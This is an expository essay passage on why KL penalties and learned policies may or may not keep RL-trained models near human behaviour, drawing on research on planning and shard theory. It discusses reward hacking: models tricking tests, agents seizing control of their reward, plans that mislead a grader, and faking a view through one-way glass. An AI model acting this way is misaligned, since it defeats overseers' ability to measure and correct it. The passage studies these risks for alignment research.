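Suppose an office assistant would never send a threatening email, but a base model trained on her work gives it a 1 percent chance. The model still predicts her very well, since her KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A trained model that copies the base model exactly incurs no KL penalty, yet it sends threats 1 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the assistant is infinite. Training a model to predict people makes the first kind of divergence small but does not limit the second.

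The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized predictor that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives shorter rules more weight. Their argument goes as follows:

1. For any rule that fits a person's past behavior, there is a variant that follows the same rule until some event happens and then does whatever earns the most reward.
2. If the event has never happened, the variant fits the past exactly as well as the original rule. No amount of past data counts against it, and it loses weight only for being longer.
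3. If describing the variant takes 20 more bits, the predictor gives it 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original rule's weight.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore still gives reward-seeking behavior a small but real probability.
5. Reinforcement learning can make that behavior nearly certain. This costs about 14 nats, and the agent incurs the cost only once, however long it carries on afterward.

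The theorem covers any event that has not happened before. Once it happens, some policy earns close to the highest reward achievable according to the base model. That policy's total KL divergence from the base model has an upper limit that depends on how many bits are needed to describe the reward function, the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the history so far. The limit does not depend on how careful the people in the training data were.

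It also doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. More data helps only because simple events gradually stop being new. But the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, so developers could loosen a safe KL limit only extremely slowly as they collect more data.

Cohen and colleagues consider near-maximal reward dangerous because an agent might get it by seizing control of its reward and stopping people from interfering. Their theorem again shows that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it. No computer can run their ideal predictor, so the result applies to real models only if their uncertainty is similar to the predictor's.

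### The silent teacher

To test this, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral both as the base model and to play a student. An agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

They first tried a fixed penalty for each token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore capped the total KL divergence in each conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

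With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and because an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5, a long silence produced a steady series of moderate rewards. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used little more of the budget, because a predictor assigns high probability to continued silence once a conversation has gone silent. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence less consistently.

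A limit of 10 nats lets an agent make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from people's than from the base model's. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time.

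When conversations were longer but the limit on total KL divergence was the same, silence was about as common under a 10-nat limit and more common under a 20-nat limit, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence.

The experiment showed that a modest KL divergence can be enough for a lasting switch to behavior that people would rarely choose. A silent teacher is unhelpful but not catastrophic, and the experiment did not test whether the most rewarding strategies are generally simple.

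Real base models can also have the opposite fault and be too confident in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained simulated robots with a KL penalty for moving away from a network that imitated experts. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the network predicted the experts' actions poorly but with more certainty. The penalty grew enormous and pulled the robots toward bad actions. Performance improved when the researchers used an imitator that became less certain in unfamiliar situations. But a less certain imitator also leaves an agent more freedom, and Cohen and colleagues expect agents to exploit that kind of uncertainty.

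### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives sending an email a 70 percent chance and waiting 30 percent, while another gives each 50 percent. The imitator sends the email 50 percent of the time and waits 30 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, it asks a person what to do.

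If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most 10 nats is then also within 10 nats of the person. The imitator therefore gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action.

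The main drawback is that people must be available to answer the imitator's queries. The probability of a query eventually approaches zero, but a new situation could always trigger another. An agent that stays this close to human behavior may also lack some of the benefits of superhuman ability. Nobody knows how to build the imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all fail to account for the same possibility.

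### Penalties that charge more for rare behavior

Another approach is to measure the distance from the base model with the chi-squared divergence instead. It takes the ratio of each output's trained probability to its base probability, squares it, averages the squares over the base model's outputs, and subtracts 1. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1 percent gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving from the first row of the table to the last cuts the KL divergence from 0.68 to 0.0002 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 4,500 to about 44 million.

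In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use chi-squared divergence to set a minimum on how much true reward improves. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the base policy. A short calculation shows why this can be enough. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy and their correlation is ρ, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). When the chi-squared divergence is *D*, no average can shift by more than √*D* standard deviations, so the error can raise the proxy by at most √(1 − ρ²) × √*D*. Any further rise must come from the true reward.

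If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, the error can add at most 0.3 standard deviations to the proxy reward. If the proxy rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward must therefore rise by at least 0.1/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. This bound holds even if the error is heavy-tailed or depends on the true reward, as long as both rewards have finite variance. However, a developer who can't measure the true reward can only estimate the correlation. The bound also applies only to the average true reward, which could rise even if the policy occasionally caused a disaster.

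Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing which situations the policies reach, as well as which actions they choose. A driver who turns the wheel slightly further at each moment may choose nearly the same actions as a careful driver but still end up off the road. They tested this kind of penalty on simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, blood sugar control and language model training, and in all four it led to higher true reward than the usual penalty based on actions. But changing what is compared isn't enough by itself, because Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when it compares the situations that policies reach.

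*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a wider family in which each divergence has an order. As the order approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL divergence. At order 2, it is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and higher orders give still more weight to large increases in probability.

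The best policy under a limit on the order-2 divergence multiplies each output's base probability by the amount its reward exceeds some threshold, and never gives outputs below the threshold. The multiplier for an output 10 points above the threshold is 10 times the multiplier for an output 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the same difference in reward makes the multiplier about 8,100 times as large.

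Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. The result holds for many heavy-tailed rewards, but not for those with tails as heavy as the 1/*x*³ tail in the table. It also does not bound true value, which could fall while the proxy rises modestly.

In experiments comparing KL and Rényi penalties, researchers trained a language model with a small reward model and used a stronger one to judge the results. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to a high power while keeping their order. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and generally leveled off. The pattern was similar when the language model learned to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. But the main experiments used the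 same coefficient for every penalty, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty overall.

### Training without a penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Published methods for training models to reason have since moved away from it. Many of these methods build on GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The original GRPO objective includes a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model, but a later version called DAPO removes that penalty (*BFS-PO*, 2026).

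According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), DAPO omits the KL penalty because moving away from the initial model is acceptable when the aim is to teach reasoning. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), a method for reasoning over long documents, drops the penalty to encourage exploration and says recent work commonly suggests doing so. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in omitting it, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO by default, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets its KL coefficients to zero. These are research recipes, and companies may train commercial models differently.

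DAPO still restricts each update through clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* sets the limits at a 20 percent fall and a 28 percent rise. But clipping compares the model with its own recent version, not the base model, so changes can accumulate. If a token's probability rose by 28 percent in each round, 84 rounds would multiply it by about a billion.

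The rewards in these methods also differ from a reward model's scores. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* gives 1 for a correct answer to a math problem, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing one, and deducts points for excessive length. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* uses a simple pass or fail. Such rewards have a maximum, so no output can earn an enormous score and the heavy-tailed failure cannot occur. A model may still find ways to pass a check without doing the task, and it then gets the same reward as it would for doing the task.

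### Why models may stay close anyway

Training without a KL penalty does not necessarily move a model far from where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model much less and preserved more of its earlier skills.

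They trace this to the source of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on its own outputs, so it can only reinforce things it already does at least occasionally. Fine-tuning may pull it toward answers it would almost never have written. A method that trained the model only on its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, so penalizing wrong answers was not the main cause. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits training on the model's own outputs, not the KL penalty, with preserving earlier skills.

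Shenfeld and colleagues prove a matching result for pass-or-fail rewards. Under certain mathematical conditions, training converges to the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model among those that always pass. If the model can represent any distribution over its possible outputs, this policy produces the same distribution as sampling the starting model repeatedly and keeping only the outputs that pass. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation can therefore apply even without an explicit KL penalty, with a pass treated as the evidence.

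The result preserves the base model's bad habits as well as its good ones. Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly 9 percent of the time and tricks the test 1 percent of the time. The policy closest to the base model that always passes tricks the test 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the task is harder, and the base model solves it honestly only 0.01 percent of the time but still tricks the test 1 percent of the time. The closest policy that always passes then tricks the test 99 percent of the time. A KL penalty would not favor honest solutions over tricks, because it reweights outputs with equal rewards equally. It would only pull their ratio back toward the base model's if the details of training had changed it.

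The measurements could also miss changes in rare behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly report the KL divergence of the base model from the trained one, the reverse of the usual penalty. This version averages over the base model's behavior, so it rises little when training makes a very rare action much more common. Raising an action's probability from one in a billion to 10 percent adds only 0.11 nats, compared with 1.7 nats in the usual direction. They also say that nobody knows whether their findings hold for the largest models.

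The KL penalty alone doesn't establish that advanced AI will stay near typical human behavior. Where developers still use one, its protection depends on the tails of the reward distribution and the base model's uncertainty. Without one, the model can adopt any policy the penalty would have allowed, including those in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, as well as policies it would have ruled out. The models researchers have tested do stay close to the base model, but only in the sense that they tend to make the smallest change that earns the reward. That change is larger when the base model rarely succeeds, so tasks that no person has ever done may require the largest departures from human behavior.

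## Search at the moment of decision and learned policies

KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model, but not how the model reaches a decision. Two chess programs might choose the same move, one by searching thousands of continuations and the other by recognizing the type of position. If both had the same error in what they valued, the first would be much more likely to find and exploit it. Beren Millidge examines this difference in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay he wrote at the AI company Conjecture.

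### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization means searching for the best option when a decision comes up, while amortized optimization means learning in advance how to map situations to good responses, then applying that mapping without a search. The learning takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many later decisions that each take little.

A commenter on the essay wrote the two objectives more simply than Millidge had. With small changes in notation, they are:

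- **Direct:** g(x) = the option y in A that minimizes L(x, y).
- **Amortized:** g(x) = f(x; φ\*), where φ\* is the φ that minimizes the average of ℓ(y, f(x; φ)) over the examples (x, y) in D.

Here x is the situation, g(x) is the system's response, and A is the set of available options. L is a loss that is low for good options. D is a set of situations paired with good responses, f is a network with adjustable weights φ, and ℓ measures how far the network's response is from the good one. The direct optimizer minimizes over options at every decision, while the amortized optimizer minimizes over weights once, before any decision.

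*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a chess puzzle that can illustrate both search at the moment of decision and learned policies. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

A planner lists White's moves, Black's replies and White's next moves. The knight move looks like a blunder right after Black's capture, but a planner that looks one move further finds the checkmate and plays it. If each side always had 30 legal moves, there would be 27,000 sequences of three moves to consider.

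A learned policy assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through the network. It plays the knight move if training on other positions has led it to give sacrifices like this one a high probability. It uses the same amount of computation for easy and hard positions.

Strong game programs usually combine search at the moment of decision with learned policies. In AlphaGo, a learned policy guides which moves the search examines, and a learned value function evaluates positions that the search does not follow to the end of the game.

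### How errors affect each kind of system

A planner examines many positions and picks the one with the highest estimated value, like someone who generates 100,000 faces and keeps the highest-scoring one. The more positions it examines, the more likely it is to find one whose value it greatly overestimates. It then steers toward that position because it scores highest.

In chess, more search also corrects errors, because following a line to checkmate replaces an estimate with the real result. This correction doesn't help if the goal itself is a flawed proxy. If a tutoring company used a planner to raise exam marks, a deeper search would predict marks more accurately, but it would also be more likely to find a way to steal the exam papers.

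A learned policy repeats what scored well in training. It can go wrong because the training signal rewarded the wrong thing, as when a tutor who earned bonuses by drilling past papers keeps drilling them. It can also generalize badly, as when the same tutor drills a pupil who is too upset to concentrate. But a tutor acting from habit won't search an unlocked drawer for exam papers unless past bonuses reinforced something similar.

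### Millidge's case for learned policies

According to Millidge, a direct optimizer with unlimited computing power would find the option that best met its objective, even if that option was completely unlike anything it had done before, while an amortized optimizer with the same power would fit its training data as closely as possible. If the data give little probability to dangerous behavior, he argues, more computing power and better algorithms should make the amortized optimizer safer, and the main remaining risk is bad generalization.

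He also thinks developers could predict how such a system will behave in unfamiliar situations before they deploy it, because neural networks improve in regular ways as their size and training data increase. One commenter found this intuitively plausible but asked why regular improvement on familiar data should make errors on unfamiliar data predictable.

Staying close to the data also limits what a system can do. Millidge gives the example of asking a text predictor for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. Its training data include no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain, so a better predictor would just imitate those guesses better.

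Millidge forecast that general-purpose AI would be a hybrid that relies mainly on learned responses, though he was highly uncertain. Learned responses take much less computation than search. Planning works well in board games but poorly when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large part or when the agent can't see everything relevant. Small errors in a long plan also grow quickly, so practical control systems make a new plan at every step. People seem to be hybrids too, acting mostly out of habit and planning when a task is new and difficult.

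*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies robot-control planners that use a network to imagine where different actions would lead. A planner that imagined five steps ahead could tell an expert's actions from random ones only if the target was within about five to ten steps, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps to complete. Even with a perfect predictor, planning failed for targets beyond the imagined steps. Such a planner would rarely find an exploit many steps away, but one that could imagine further ahead might.

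### Training as a search

Millidge's claim that behavior stays near the data is strongest for a model that imitates a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own examples. A commenter on the essay pointed out that developers would use extra computing power mostly to give the agent more experience, not to fit the same experience more closely. With enough experience, the data would include the unwanted solutions a planner would find, and the policy would learn to repeat them. Removing them from the data might be as hard as keeping a planner away from them.

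Suppose an untrained policy finds an exploit once in a million attempts. Someone who ran the policy 100 times would almost certainly never see the exploit. A training run of 100 million attempts would produce it at least 100 times, and each success would make the policy more likely to repeat it. The search would end before anyone used the finished model, but the model would have learned to use the exploit habitually.

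Even so, testers have a better chance of noticing a learned exploit that appears in many situations than one that a planner's search produces once. And a policy that does no searching of its own won't find new exploits if it gets more time.

### Learning from the results of search

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, turned the results of search into training data. The open chess program Leela Chess Zero uses the same method, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*:

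1. A network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game from each position.
2. A search explores the possible continuations, visiting a move more often if it has a higher probability or a better predicted result.
3. The program plays a game against itself, using a search like this to choose each move.
4. Training adjusts the network's probabilities to match the share of visits each move received, and its predictions to match how the game ended.
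5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

If the network gave the knight sacrifice a 5 percent probability but the search spent 90 percent of its visits on it, training would raise that probability toward 90 percent. After many rounds of training, the network plays well without search. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's network alone reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

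This policy stays close to its data, but those data are a planner's choices rather than people's. If the planner had exploited an error in its objective, the policy would have learned to do the same, with a fraction of the computation per decision. Chess programs have some protection against this because the rules determine who has won, but a policy that learned from a planner aiming for high exam marks would have none.

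### Networks that search internally

A network might also learn to run a search internally. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization for this possibility. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for options that score well on some objective, which may differ from the one its developers used in training. If learned policies often contain planners, they could lose their safety advantage over planners.

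Millidge thought that current networks would have difficulty implementing a powerful search, because they make a fixed number of calculations for each output and can't loop or branch as a tree search does. He was unsure about this and thought new designs might change it. One commenter replied that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs. Another warned that a policy can look goal-directed without doing any search. Researchers have to look inside networks to determine whether they search.

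Jenner and colleagues studied the chess network Leela with its external search switched off. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and copied the network's internal activity for one square of the changed board into its calculation for the original. This shows how much the network's choice of move depends on what it has stored about that square.

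The square where White's *next* move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Disrupting it in one middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of 6.6 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Disrupting the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the odds by a factor of only about 1.7. A simple classifier could also predict from the network's activity where that later move would land, with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

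This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would count as search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

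Looking ahead does not always determine what the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues examined 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output favored another. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted toward safer moves. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

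In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result for the correct move than for the move it chose. So a system can look ahead, rate one option higher and still act on a habit that favors another. But such habits don't reliably restrain optimization. A search of the kind used in training gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average, so training on these positions would probably have weakened the habit. The full program also found the correct moves when it ran with enough search.

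The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner or model of the game. For each square, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the agent's internal activity, the direction in which the agent would next step onto that square or push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route for the whole puzzle.

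The researchers then added signals to the agent's activity to make it plan a longer route than usual. It followed the longer route 56 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the layer and the type of puzzle, compared with 4 to 34 percent for random signals. The agent built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and appeared to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. Forcing it to wait five steps before moving improved its plans.

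This agent repeats its calculations several times per move, so it can loop, which Millidge thought most networks could not do. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an agent built on a standard image-recognition design without such loops. So limiting a network to a fixed number of calculations does not reliably prevent it from planning, at least in small worlds with simple rules.

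### Planning in language models

Language models plan much less than this within a single pass. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably.

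Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme that larger models were preparing, the models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line had. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, however, found that it chose a rhyming word in advance and built the line around it.

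Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* how easy it is to mistake information for a plan. In the largest models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme 63 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so those two models weren't using the information stored there.

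*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that how far ahead a model calculates also depends on the task. The paper found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't end up using. A search would need this information, but a model could keep it without comparing the options.

None of this shows a language model searching internally for outcomes in the world. But planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 models, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might increase the pressure to plan. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, whereas one that learns by predicting existing text always gets the correct next word, even after a bad guess.

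### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Everything it writes becomes input for its next step, so it can compute for longer than a single pass through the network allows, try several approaches and abandon those that fail. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the internal planning behind this text extends only a short way ahead, and that early signs of the final answer reflect a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan. Much of the search therefore seems to happen in the text, where people can read it.

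Reasoning models are trained in a way that resembles AlphaZero's training. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the successful chains. In AlphaZero, this loop produced a policy far better than the one it started with. Researchers disagree about whether it does the same for language models or only makes them better at finding answers they could already produce.

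Researchers usually test whether training extends what a model can solve by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, pass@1 is 1 percent but pass@256 is about 92 percent. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts, and concluded that training doesn't extend what a model can solve.

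Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, pass@1 on two difficult tests barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

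But 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If its chance of success were 0.1 percent per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time. Some of the apparently new solutions may therefore be ones the model could already produce, but only rarely, before training made them common.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's answers account for the gains from RL training. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright",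 the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent alone.

So most of the improvement came from a few decisions, after which the untrained model could do the rest. But it would not normally have made those decisions, and making its most probable answers even more probable did not recover the gain on these problems. Over 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone, partly because it kept more of the untrained model's variety.

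Studies of what changes inside the networks reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and treats them as evidence of new abilities. Both could be right, since a model might keep its old way of detecting mistakes while learning something else.

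The results fit Millidge's picture fairly well for the small models in these experiments. Training mostly made their existing abilities more reliable and added a few new ones. This is only somewhat reassuring, because training would spread an exploit in the same way, by making something the model rarely does more likely. The experiments also don't show what much longer training does to much larger models.

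### Computing power as optimization pressure

Developers can add a further search after training with best-of-*n* selection, for example by keeping an attempt that passes a test. This is direct optimization on top of a learned policy.

As with training on a pass-or-fail reward, the danger is greatest on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task, but each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tricking the test. The chance that at least one attempt tricks the test is 63 percent with 1,000 attempts and 99 percent with 5,000. People are also most likely to use extra computing power on hard tasks like this.

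Thinking for longer about a single answer has a less predictable effect. No outside test ranks the alternatives, so the optimization pressure depends on how many the model considers and how it judges them. The model might notice that a plan would cause harm, or find a cleverer way to get a high score.

Reasoning models are therefore hybrids of habit and search, as Millidge forecast, but a user can increase the amount of search a thousandfold without changing the policy. Training can also make this search less useful by making a model's attempts too alike. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can erase correct answers that a model gives only rarely, and it recommends protecting them. But if the test for correctness has a flaw, protecting rare answers that pass will also protect rare exploits, and a long enough search will find them.

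## Holding a value without maximizing a score

Someone who collects 5,000 attempts at a task and keeps the highest-scoring one is searching for the scorer's errors, even if unintentionally. A planning agent might do the same with its own judgment by carrying out whichever plan it rates highest, but Turner thinks it doesn't have to. His argument covers agents that make and compare plans as well as those that rely on amortized optimization, so it would matter even if advanced AI searched a great deal.

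### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating

Turner set out the argument in several essays in 2022, using the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Suppose the AI has an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims mainly or only at getting a high prediction from the grader, Turner calls this grader optimization. The actor will then make diamonds only while that is the best way to get a high prediction.

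Suppose the best honest plan would produce a million diamonds, and the grader predicts this correctly. Another plan would produce none, but it contains an argument that misleads the grader into predicting a billion. An agent that wants a high prediction would choose the misleading plan even if it knew the plan would produce no diamonds, while an agent that wants diamonds and knows the same thing would reject it. Making the grader more accurate on ordinary plans would not change either agent's choice.

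Turner tells a parable about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans she would rate as hard work. At first he would study either way. But a son who cares about her ratings might notice that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher too highly, so he would study a little less and spend more time near the gym. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover that writing certain symbols on a blackboard would make his mental model of her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A son who cared about hard work would have no reason to look for such symbols.

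This can happen without anyone tampering with equipment, because the grader could be a hypothetical judgment, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. An agent can rate plans without being a grader optimizer. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using his judgment to have a good time. He would be a grader optimizer only if his one goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

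In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that the trouble comes from having an AI maximize a grader's output, not from the complexity of human values. Researchers have failed to specify a safe grader even for simple goals, such as making diamonds or putting a strawberry on a plate. He is 95 percent confident that any grader for a real-world task will give high ratings to some plans that have nothing to do with the task. He acknowledges that researchers' failures could also mean alignment is hard, but he thinks they count at least partly against this design.

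### What reward does to a policy

In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a grader optimizer, even though it raises a policy's reward. After a rewarded action, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. The policy may never represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal, like the tutor who earns bonuses but teaches because they like explaining things.

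Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the final goal. Turner also points to people, whose brains learn partly from internal reward signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing those signals. Turner infers that past rewards helped form the soldier's loyalty, and that the loyalty now guides him directly.

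This explains how a policy could end up with a goal other than reward, but not which goal it will have. In one of Turner's examples, a developer watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. The AI could earn the same reward by covering the glass with a screen that convincingly showed it reaching the coin. If training has made it want gold coins, it has no reason to do so. But if the developer never rewarded it differently for gold and silver coins, it might have learned to want both.

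Turner discussed this case with Evan Hubinger and wrote a summary of Hubinger's view that Hubinger accepted. Hubinger thought that a developer who was sure of getting an AI that wanted gold coins could ignore the weakness in the reward. But he thought the developer should still worry about it in practice, because better rewards help rule out an AI that wants silver coins and may discourage deception. A later reviewer of the essay agreed that reward works like a chisel, but thought this made alignment harder because developers would have even less control over what the AI ended up wanting.

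### Values as influences on decisions

Turner worked with Quintin Pope on shard theory, an account of how learning produces values. It describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, called shards, that particular situations activate. Someone who values candy might have learned the following responses, among thousands of others:

- If candy is in view, reach for it.
- If hungry and low on sugar, and candy is obtainable, make a plan to get some.
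- If slightly hungry and someone mentions candy, salivate.

Removing the third response or starting the planning at a slightly different level of hunger would hardly matter, because the person would still seek out candy. But if every response referred to flowers instead, the person would have a completely different value and eat flowers when hungry. Shard theory therefore predicts that some errors in a value are harmless and others change it entirely.

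On this account, a value has no score for the agent to maximize. Turner doubts that any part of a person's brain computes a number that would be highest in a life with plenty of candy. Something other than candy might excite the neurons involved most strongly. A trained system also need not choose the option it evaluates most highly, as the chess network showed when it predicted a better result from a sacrifice but played a safer move.

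Turner answers Soares's request for the most face-like image possible with examples from friendship and romance. People have a concept of a potential friend, and something might activate that concept more strongly than any real friend could. Turner doubts that anyone, on reflection, would most want to befriend it. He also says that he is looking for a good romantic relationship, and that his concept of an awesome relationship helps him recognize one. He isn't looking for the relationship that would activate that concept most strongly.

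But he concedes that if he ever considered a plan that activated the concept as strongly as possible, he would be very inclined to pursue it. He is protected because he is unlikely to think of such a plan and would not want to look for one.

### When imperfect values are good enough

Turner concludes that an AI's values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. Two pupils who care about school may differ in how much they care about grades and learning. One might practice test-taking tricks and the other might forget a quiz while reading a physics book, but both will probably learn a lot and get good grades. A value can even fail completely in some situations without causing disaster, if those situations are rare. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a certain vacation home. If the man knows this, he can avoid the house.

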